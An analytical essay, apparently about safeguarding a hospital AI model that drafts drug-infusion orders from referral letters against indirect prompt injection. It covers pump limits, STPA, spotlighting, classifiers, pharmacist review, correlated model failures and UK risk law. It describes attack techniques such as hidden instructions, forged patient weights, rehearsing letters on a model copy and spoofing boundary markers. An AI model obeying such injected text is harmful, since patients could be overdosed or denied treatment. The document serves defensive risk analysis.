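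The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. The calculation that saved the student used the aircraft's position and motion, and would have been the same if he had been awake but mistaken about his height. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. This would help the hospital greatly, because a new version of the model would make the existing red-team results out of date, but the evidence for the pump limits would still be valid.

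The Simplex architecture, a well-established form of run-time assurance, combines a complex controller that performs well but has not been fully verified, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the original design, engineers certify the decision module and backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

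The switch has to happen early enough. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, C_A, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, from a smaller safe set, C_S. If a system starts in the safe set, its controller can keep it there:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀, where C_S ⊆ C_A

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set. But it isn't in the safe set, because no brakes could stop it in time. Some drugs pose a similar problem for a pump. An opioid's effect on breathing can peak several minutes after the drug enters the vein, so a pump that stopped only when the patient's breathing became dangerously slow might stop too late.

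The backup also has to be safe. Stopping the pump is right for an opioid overdose, but could kill a patient who is being given a drug to keep their blood pressure up. For that kind of drug, the pump might continue at the last rate a pharmacist approved and sound an alarm.

Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems that are separate from the control computer. The control computer might keep a tank at the right level by adjusting a valve. If the level passes a fixed mark, a different sensor signals a different processor, which closes a different valve. An intruder who takes over the control computer can't also disable the safety system, unless the plant has connected them in a way that lets the computer change it. Engineers also grade the safety system's reliability separately, by safety integrity level. The pump limit does the same job for the assistant. A second language model that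 checked the first would be a much weaker substitute, because the same letter might fool both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues that in autonomous vehicles and other machines, duplicating a learned component gives poor protection against design faults that the copies share.

### Deriving the limits from unsafe actions

The pump came with a maximum rate, but the hospital has to work out the other limits itself. It can do so with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), an analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, then identifies the hazards that could lead to them, the unsafe control actions that could create those hazards, and the constraints that would prevent those actions.

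For the hospital, the loss is a patient's death or injury. The hazards include a patient receiving too much of a drug or going without a necessary one. The control action is an order to a pump. Analysts using STPA examine how that order could be unsafe if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, continued for too long, or stopped too soon.

| Unsafe control action | Limit that ordinary code can enforce | What an attacker can still do |
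|---|---|---|
| The rate is too high | The pump refuses any rate above the maximum for the drug | Order the maximum for a patient who can tolerate only half |
| The drug is wrong | The ordering software rejects drugs on the patient's allergy list | Order an unnecessary drug that isn't on the list |
| An order is missing | The draft must mark each of the patient's current drugs as continued, changed or stopped | Mark a necessary drug as stopped, or leave out a new one |
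| An order is late | An alarm sounds if nobody has approved an order within an hour | Delay treatment for just under an hour |
| The infusion runs too long | The pump stops at a set time unless staff renew the order | Keep an unnecessary infusion running until then |

The table doesn't include causes. A hidden instruction, a hallucination and a dropped decimal point can all make the rate ten times too high, and the same limit blocks the wrong rate in each case. This suits prompt injection well, because a team of pharmacists could probably list the ways an order can hurt a patient, while nobody can list every letter that might hijack a model. A full STPA goes on to investigate how each unsafe action might come about, but the hospital can set its limits before that stage.

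*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is an agent that reschedules meetings and accidentally tells colleagues about the user's medical appointment. The method starts from what each person affected by the agent values, treats the opposite as a loss, and turns the resulting requirements into rules that software outside the agent checks at every tool call. The rules can forbid an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user first. Rules that require an action are especially useful to a hospital, because software can use them to catch a missing drug.

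Doshi and colleagues also modeled their design mathematically and used a tool called Alloy to check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. These results support the design, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

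### Harm within the permitted limits

Suppose a patient needs 4 mg of an opioid an hour, and the pump allows up to 10 mg. If a hostile letter gets the assistant to order 40 mg and the pharmacist misses it, the pump blocks the order. If the order is for 10 mg instead, the pump delivers two and a half times the right dose. The hospital could set a lower maximum for each patient based on weight and age, but patients who match on both can still need very different doses, so a limit that never blocked a legitimate order would also let some harmful ones through.

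The wrong drug at a permitted rate is worse, because the pump can't detect the error. An allergy check catches some of these errors, but not an order for a sedative the patient doesn't need. A missing order never reaches the pump, and the rule about current drugs doesn't help if the letter was supposed to start a new drug.

Attackers can also turn the safeguards against the hospital. If someone gets the assistant to request 40 mg for every patient on a ward, the pumps will reject every order. This prevents overdoses, but no patient will receive the drug until staff write the orders by hand. That delay might be enough for an attacker to extort the hospital. The hospital therefore needs enough pharmacists to work without the assistant at short notice, which will be difficult if it bought the assistant to reduce the number of pharmacists it employs.

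### When the hospital can rely on a limit

The hospital might claim that, whatever the assistant outputs, no pump will exceed the maximum rate in the pharmacy's table. This is true only if every order goes through the check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes the equivalent point about Simplex, which guarantees safety only if the decision module and backup controller run correctly in every control cycle. A limit inside the pump is hard to bypass because it applies even when a nurse types in the rate. A check in the ordering software is easier to bypass. If the assistant can message nurses, an attacker might get it to ask one to set up an infusion directly.

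The check must also not rely on facts supplied by the model. Software that calculates a maximum dose from the patient's weight should take the weight from the hospital's scales, not from the assistant's summary of the letter. The pump also needs to identify the drug independently, for instance from a barcode on the bag. If it relied on the assistant, and the assistant identified a bag of morphine as salt water, the pump would apply the limit for salt water and could kill the patient.

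Finally, the limits have to be right. A misplaced decimal point in the pharmacy's table would defeat the safeguard even if the pump worked as designed, and a limit set for adults could allow a lethal dose for a newborn. The assistant should not have permission to edit the table, and a second pharmacist should check each change. Hobbs and colleagues add that guarantees based on a model of a system no longer hold if the real system behaves very differently. The hospital would face this problem if it used limits set for typical patients in intensive care.

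These conditions are demanding, but engineers know how to check them. A tester can try every drug in the table just below and just above its maximum, a task that can be completed, unlike trying every possible letter.

### Open-ended tasks

Some evidence from general-purpose agents supports the objection that safe limits can be written for pumps but not for open-ended work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's judgement, so an attacker who influenced those judgements would have many chances to steer the agent through steps its plan allowed. Doshi and colleagues also find general-purpose agents hard to secure, because their wide scope makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements.

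Engineers can set a safety limit without specifying how to do the task well. The F-16's safety system didn't need a theory of good flying, because hitting the ground is fatal on every mission. Similarly, a hospital can set a maximum infusion rate for an opioid without specifying how to prescribe it. Many open-ended tasks affect the physical world through only a few devices, such as a pump, a valve or a brake, and engineers can limit what those devices do even if the steps before that are unpredictable.

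The objection is much stronger when the harm from an action depends on the particular case. A fixed limit can't distinguish a necessary sedative order from an unnecessary one if both specify the same drug at the same rate. The hospital could narrow the task, for example by letting the assistant continue existing drugs but not start new ones. That would block many wrong-drug attacks but also remove much of the reason for buying the assistant. If the hospital keeps the wider task, a wrong but plausible order can get past every limit described here, and the only person who might notice it is a pharmacist with a long queue of other drafts.

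## Filters, monitoring and human approval as layers of defence

An order for an unnecessary sedative at an ordinary rate gets past every fixed limit. To make such an order less likely to be drafted and more likely to be caught, the hospital can mark the referral letter as untrusted, screen the model's input and output, have a pharmacist approve each draft, and watch the logs for signs of an attack. Each layer stops some attacks and misses others, so the hospital needs to know how many would get past all of them.

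### Marking the letter

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes spotlighting, a set of techniques that Microsoft researchers developed for marking untrusted text and tested on GPT models of the time. Software alters the text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. The simplest version puts symbols at the start and end of the document. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. Encoding rewrites the document in a standard computer code that strong models can read.

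The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a simple injection instructing the model to reply with a single keyword. More than half of these attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo when the documents were unmarked. Putting symbols at each end of the document roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% when the model was summarising, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not worsen the model's results on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, and the model sometimes made mistakes while decoding. In a hospital, the model could misread a dose this way, so the defence could itself cause an accident.

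These attacks were not adapted to the defence, and Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew the boundary symbols could imitate them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting works mainly by changing how the injected phrases split into tokens. This suggests that spotlighting makes familiar attack phrases less effective without teaching the model whose text to trust. Nasr and colleagues later beat each of the three prompting defences they tested more than 95% of the time. Marking adds almost no overhead, so the hospital may as well use it, but it should count for very little in a safety argument.

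### Classifiers on the way in and out

A classifier is a model trained to score how likely a text is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's version, which starts from a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses this list to write training examples. One classifier then scores each prompt, while another rescores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

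*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It begins with a probe, a calculation on the protected model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe sends the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours, on an early prototype | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
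| Result of human testing | No attack got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | One attack answered more than five of eight questions, and none answered all eight |
| Automated testing | Refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers | Not comparable |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of running the model | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead |

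The 2025 results come from two versions of the system. People attacked a prototype that refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, which faced only automated tests. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a system of the 2025 type again, they found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Four of the attacks got the system to answer every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and these took an average of 27 hours to find.

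The 2026 system is probably stronger, but a count of one weakness in 198,000 attempts is too small to be sure. If the system were as weak as the older one, that many attempts would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid testing programme also beat an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The hospital can't apply these results directly to its assistant. Anthropic's classifiers screen for information about weapons, which is often recognisable from its subject. Whether a morphine order is suitable depends on the patient, so a classifier can't detect an unsuitable one from the order alone. The count of serious weaknesses also leaves out attacks that obtained answers to only one or two questions, and someone attacking the hospital may need only one order.

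False alarms can also make human review less reliable. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of letters, the hospital's 20,000 letters a year would produce ten false alarms, which staff could easily check. But if only one letter in 100,000 is hostile, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real attack, even if the classifier caught every attack. After releasing dozens of harmless letters, staff may well release a hostile one.

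### What the pharmacist has to see

A pharmacist can reject a bad draft only if she has the information needed to see that it is wrong. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists what hospital pharmacists check, including the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, and the order's dose, route, frequency and duration. In a Saudi study, *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, the method pharmacists most often described was recalculating the dose from the child's weight and comparing it with a reference range.

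This works well against a tenfold overdose, but much less well if the attacker supplied the weight.

| Wrong draft | What would expose it | Why she might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the usual dose | A reference range | She is in a hurry |
| A dose for 90 kg when the patient weighs 45 | A weight from the hospital's own scales | She recalculates with the weight from the letter |
| A sedative the patient doesn't need | The diagnosis and history | The drug is common and the dose is normal |
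| A necessary drug left out | The patient's current drugs and the original letter | The draft contains nothing odd |

The approval screen should therefore show the original letter, the hospital's own measurements and the patient's current drugs next to the draft, and give the source of each fact. A summary written by the assistant is a poor substitute, because the letter that corrupted the order could corrupt the summary too.

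She also needs time. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions, most for one to three drugs. Working alone, they took an average of 2.33 minutes per prescription and caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate ones, or 55%. At that speed, reviewing 20,000 drafts a year would take nearly 800 hours.

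In 51 of the 62 errors, the drug didn't suit the patient's diagnosis, which makes the study unusually relevant to plausible but wrong orders. Both pharmacists had less than three years' experience, and a senior one might do better. But no attacker had chosen these errors to look convincing, and errors chosen that way might be harder to catch.

The way pharmacists work can also make a large difference. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese infusion-preparation service where pharmacists rechecked about 40,000 software-approved prescriptions under each of two working methods. They rejected 0.24% under one and 1% under the other. If errors were similarly common in both batches, the less effective method missed at least three quarters of them.

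### When the computer has already suggested an answer

The pharmacists in Liu's unaided test checked doctors' prescriptions, but the hospital's pharmacist will check a computer's draft, which adds the problem of automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues of how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists rating 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Staff would probably come to trust a hospital assistant in the same way, over months of good drafts before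 the first hostile letter arrived.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. ChatGPT's advice was sound for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points.

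An experiment with pharmacists found a smaller effect. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of pills and reject any that didn't match the prescription. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong pills. They rejected 76.7% when the AI wrongly approved the pills, and 83.3% when it also displayed how uncertain it was. Each pharmacist saw only two of these wrong approvals, so the last two figures are 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, too small a difference to show that displaying uncertainty helps. It may be more worrying that pharmacists working without AI missed nearly a fifth of the wrong pills in a task that required only matching pictures.

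Asking the assistant to explain its draft may not help. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't reliably prevent this and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the hospital, a hostile letter could influence the explanation as well as the order.

A separate checking program looks more promising. In Liu's study, pharmacists caught 61 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions in less than half the time when a language model had first screened them against the drugs' package inserts. But the model had flagged all 62, so the result shows how pharmacists perform when the checker is right. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* found a smaller benefit across 91 error scenarios, where pharmacists working with a model reached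 61% accuracy. Neither study tested a checker under attack.

The pharmacist will probably catch most doses outside the reference range. The hospital has little basis for assuming that she catches much more than half of the drafts that include a plausible but unnecessary drug, and HSE's usual allowance of one error in ten looks optimistic for these. The hospital could measure her catch rate by planting wrong drafts in her queue and removing any she approves before they reach a pump.

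The nurse who starts the infusion provides another check, but perhaps a weak one. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to patients, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps, and only 48% checked the dose.

### Three layers that each miss a tenth

Suppose that marking, a classifier and the pharmacist each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

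0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that one attack in twenty is of a kind that defeats all three. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If m is each layer's overall miss rate and c is the share of attacks that defeats every layer, the total is:

c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))³

With m at 10% and c at 5%, this comes to 5.01%, so about 501 of 10,000 attacks get through instead of 10. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, because each layer misses 1,000 of the 10,000.

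Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A forged letter giving a false patient weight could do this at the hospital. Marking would not help because the letter contains no injected instruction, the classifier would not flag it because it reads like ordinary medical prose, and the pharmacist's calculation would agree with the draft because both use the same weight. A fourth layer that relied on the letter would also fail, so the total would stay at about 5%.

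Even 5% may be too low, because it is based on a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who finds a letter that defeats all three layers can send only letters of that kind. The hospital should therefore test the layers together and record how many attacks reach the pump, as well as how many each layer stops.

It can also choose layers that are likely to fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier made more independent errors than two external classifiers did, and together blocked more attacks. A weight from the hospital's scales helps for the same reason, because the letter can't change it.

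### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes, because if the programs fail independently, the system should be far more reliable than any one of them.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results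 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

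Knight and Leveson's result meant that calculations assuming independence could overstate reliability. They cautioned that it might not extend to other programs, and said it didn't make the method useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs.

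*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of them computed the wrong circle around three points. Changing the agent or programming language didn't remove the overlap.

Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Voting easily corrected mistakes that one program made alone, but was much less effective against mistakes that several shared.

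### Models checking models

The hospital might have several language models check each draft, and accept the draft only if most of them approve. Tests on ordinary questions suggest that this would add less protection than it would if the models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

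In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

Those mistakes are accidental, but an attacker can also write a letter that fools several models into making the same mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) recognises this danger in its system for approving changes to cloud computers, where a varied panel of models votes and some can veto. It reports that the panel reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% to 0.3%. But He and Yu designed both the system and the simulated scenarios, and they left ambiguous cases out of the results, so this is weak evidence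 about a hospital under attack.

A second model would be more useful if it never read the letter. The hospital could give it the draft order, the patient's existing record and the official drug information, and have it flag any inconsistencies. An injection in the letter couldn't reach this checker unless the assistant copied it into the draft, which the hospital could prevent by limiting the draft to a drug code and numbers. The checker would still have trouble checking an order based on a new diagnosis in the letter, because that diagnosis wouldn't be in the patient's record.

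### How long before someone stops it

The hospital would log each letter, prompt, tool call, draft and approval somewhere the assistant can't alter. Logging doesn't block anything by itself, but anomaly detection software can compare the logs with the usual pattern and raise an alarm if, say, one clinic's letters suddenly lead to three times as many opioid orders. A single hostile letter may not change the pattern enough to trigger an alarm.

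When an alarm does sound, its value depends on the time from the first successful attack to containment:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the harm

Suppose the assistant can send records outside the hospital, and at 9:00 an attacker's letter makes it start leaking 200 an hour. Someone notices at 11:00, a manager decides at 11:30 to shut the assistant down, and it stops at 11:45. The hospital can't recover the 550 records the attacker already has, but the shutdown protects the other 49,450. Without a response, he could have taken all 50,000 in about ten days.

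The same response may not help a patient whose pump began delivering an unnecessary opioid at 9:05, because she could stop breathing long before 11:00. Containment would then protect only later patients from the same letter or a copy of it. It would help more with slower harms, such as the omission of a daily drug that the patient can safely take a few hours late.

When treatment isn't urgent, the hospital could hold each approved order for an hour while the separate checks run, though an emergency patient can't wait that long. Software also has to finish its checks before it releases the order. A fault in the system that Sharma and colleagues tested let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and a complete medication order can be shorter than that.

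The hospital can test a claim such as "staff will stop the assistant within 30 minutes of an alarm" with unannounced drills, including at night. The drills would show how quickly people decide and act. They would show much less about how long people take to notice a problem, because an order for a common drug at a normal dose may never raise an alarm.

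## Residual risk and the uses it rules out

Even with pump limits, filters, a pharmacist and logs, some hostile letters will lead to a harmful infusion. The hospital has to decide which tasks are worth that remaining risk. Safety law and medical device standards offer tests, but these depend on how likely the harm is, and the hospital doesn't know how often anyone will attack it or how often an attack will work.

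### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a tolerable risk as one that society is willing to live with for certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. People can tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk, taken from earlier work on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

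The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may omit a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore still adopt a safeguard when the burden only slightly outweighs the risk.

To see what this test needs, suppose the hospital could pay a second pharmacist £100,000 a year to recheck every order for a new drug. She would catch half of the harmful orders that the first pharmacist missed. If the hospital values a serious injury at £2 million, and attackers get n seriously harmful orders past the first pharmacist each year, then:

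value of harm avoided = n × ½ × £2 million = n × £1 million

If n is 0.01, the second pharmacist prevents £10,000 of harm a year, a tenth of her cost, and the hospital could argue that the expense is grossly disproportionate. If n is 1, she prevents £1 million of harm a year, ten times her cost, and the hospital has to hire her. Red-team results alone can't determine n, because it also depends on how many people want to attack the hospital.

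The ALARP test is still useful for cheap measures. Taking a patient's weight from the hospital's own scales costs so little that the hospital should do it for any plausible n. HSE also expects controls to meet relevant good practice whatever the risk estimate, and doesn't accept uncertainty as a reason not to take preventive action. But the hospital could take every reasonable measure and still not know whether the remaining risk was in the unacceptable region. It would still have to decide without a figure, since *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three classes to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable".

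### Benefit against residual risk

Medical device manufacturers use a different test, from ISO 14971, which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels (ISO, 2019). If a risk doesn't meet those criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's medical benefit. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes draft guidance under which this analysis should generally leave out purely theoretical risks and benefits and rely on objective evidence.

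A trial could provide evidence of the benefit, for example by showing that the assistant prevents 12 serious prescribing errors a year. No trial would show how many attacks to expect, but it would be a mistake for a supplier to call attacks theoretical and count them as zero. Lee and colleagues got commercial models to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, which is objective evidence that attacks can work, though not of how often anyone will try.

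The guidance that accompanies the standard (ISO, 2020) has separate clauses on security vulnerabilities and on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. One practical approach is to calculate how many successful attacks would cancel the benefit. Here, 12 a year would do so if each did as much harm as a prevented error would have done. An attacker with one working letter could exceed that number in a morning by sending versions of it for 13 different patients. If the hospital could show that its safeguards would stop any such series of attacks after three patients, it would take more than four series a year to outweigh the benefit.

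### What the agencies advise

David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He doesn't say how an organisation should decide what it can tolerate, and his "may" leaves room for exceptions.

CISA and its eight partner agencies sort uses of AI in operational technology by the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into layers, from field devices up to business networks.

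| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Providing data to train models, mostly predictive ones |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early detection of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
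| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of operational data |

The agencies present the uses in the table as established or potential, which doesn't mean they permit them. A language model at level 4 or 5 might work on data exported from equipment at lower levels, whereas the hospital assistant's orders go down to a pump. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the operational network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network.

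The agencies also write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate. They cover prompt injection in a separate entry on cybersecurity, so this advice doesn't address attackers. If a future model hardly ever hallucinated, this reason would be weaker, but the model could still be open to attack.

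ASD's ACSC and its five partners advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. That advice is partly at odds with the limit to low-risk tasks, but the agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. They consider current methods of evaluating agents immature. Until those methods and the relevant standards improve, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. A drug infusion is hard to reverse because the hospital can't remove the drug once it is in the patient's vein.

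None of this guidance includes a test for borderline uses.

### The argument for exclusion

A stricter rule would exclude a use of a language model when all four of these statements are true:

1. A wrong output could cause severe harm.
2. Attackers can get text into the model's input.
3. Nobody can put a useful upper limit on how often they would succeed.
4. No independent safeguard would catch the wrong output before it did harm.

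The rule also assumes that whoever wants to use the system must show that the risk is tolerable. Someone who thinks critics should have to prove it intolerable could accept all four statements and still reject the conclusion. HSE's approach to uncertainty favours the rule's assumption, as does ordinary practice in safety-critical industries, where an operator can't run a plant just because nobody has proved it dangerous.

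If any one of the statements is false, the case for exclusion fails.

| What is different | Example | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm isn't possible | The assistant orders only plain skin moisturisers | Tolerate some successful attacks |
| Attackers can't reach the input | The model reads only measurements from the hospital's own equipment | Use ordinary failure rates, while guarding against insiders and poisoned training data |
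| Success has a known upper limit | Many independent red teams have failed with a stated budget | Put the limit into either test, for attackers with that budget |
| An independent safeguard catches the output | The pump refuses a tenfold overdose | Rely on the tested reliability of the pump |

A use that escapes exclusion still has to pass the ordinary tests. Skin moisturisers might not be worth the cost of the software.

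An upper limit on attackers' success rate is the hardest of these to obtain. Even if ten red teams all failed, the true rate could still be around one attacker in four, and the result might not hold after the next model update.

### Attacks found in the wild

Records of real attacks might show how often attacks occur. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases, then reviewed the matches and removed harmless ones such as tutorials. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had added about four fifths of the injections themselves. In the full collection, which included results from two other search services, common aims were protecting content, detecting AI crawlers and improving a reputation. The 13 models tested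 on such pages complied at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the software preserved the page's structure.

Google ran a similar search and found mainly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

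These figures could give false reassurance. If one letter in 124,000 were hostile, the hospital would receive one about every six years, and if 8% of those worked, it would suffer one successful attack in nearly eighty years. But someone who writes to a hospital has chosen a target, whereas the author of a hostile web page is usually waiting for whichever AI system happens to visit. Both searches also relied on known phrases, so they would miss a forged letter that gives a false weight.

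Later reports describe more deliberate attacks, though some come from companies that sell protection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports the firm Forever Security's claim that it stopped a live attack through an agent on a customer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security studied 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the add-on skills for agents that Ox Security flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related attack on tools. This figure doesn't show how common such attacks are among all skills.

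Established businesses can also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had sent agents prompts designed to obtain local data, as an anti-abuse measure, and would stop doing so.

None of these cases involved a referral letter or a drug order, so the hospital can't use them to estimate how often it would be attacked this way. But they make a hostile letter hard to dismiss as far-fetched, and HSE expects employers to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, including foreseeable behaviour.

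### Staff can be fooled too

Harm from forged letters is spread differently across hospitals when the letters deceive a model than when they deceive staff. If the model is no easier to fool than a doctor, the average harm from one letter may well be the same, so excluding the model for a weakness that staff share can look like a double standard unless this difference is considered.

Suppose 200 hospitals receive the same letter. In one case, a different doctor reads it at each hospital, and each doctor has an independent 5% chance of being fooled. In the other, all 200 hospitals use the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the letter works on it at every hospital.

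| | 200 doctors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals fooled | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 30 are fooled | Less than one in a million | 5% |

An attacker can raise the 5% chance of success by rehearsing. If he first tries 60 different letters on his own copy of the model, each with an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one will work. He can then send only that letter to all 200 hospitals.

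HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the test of gross disproportion to consider societal risk as well as individual risk. A letter poses the same average risk to a patient whether or not hospitals share a model, but a simultaneous failure at 200 hospitals is likely enough to worry about only if they share one.

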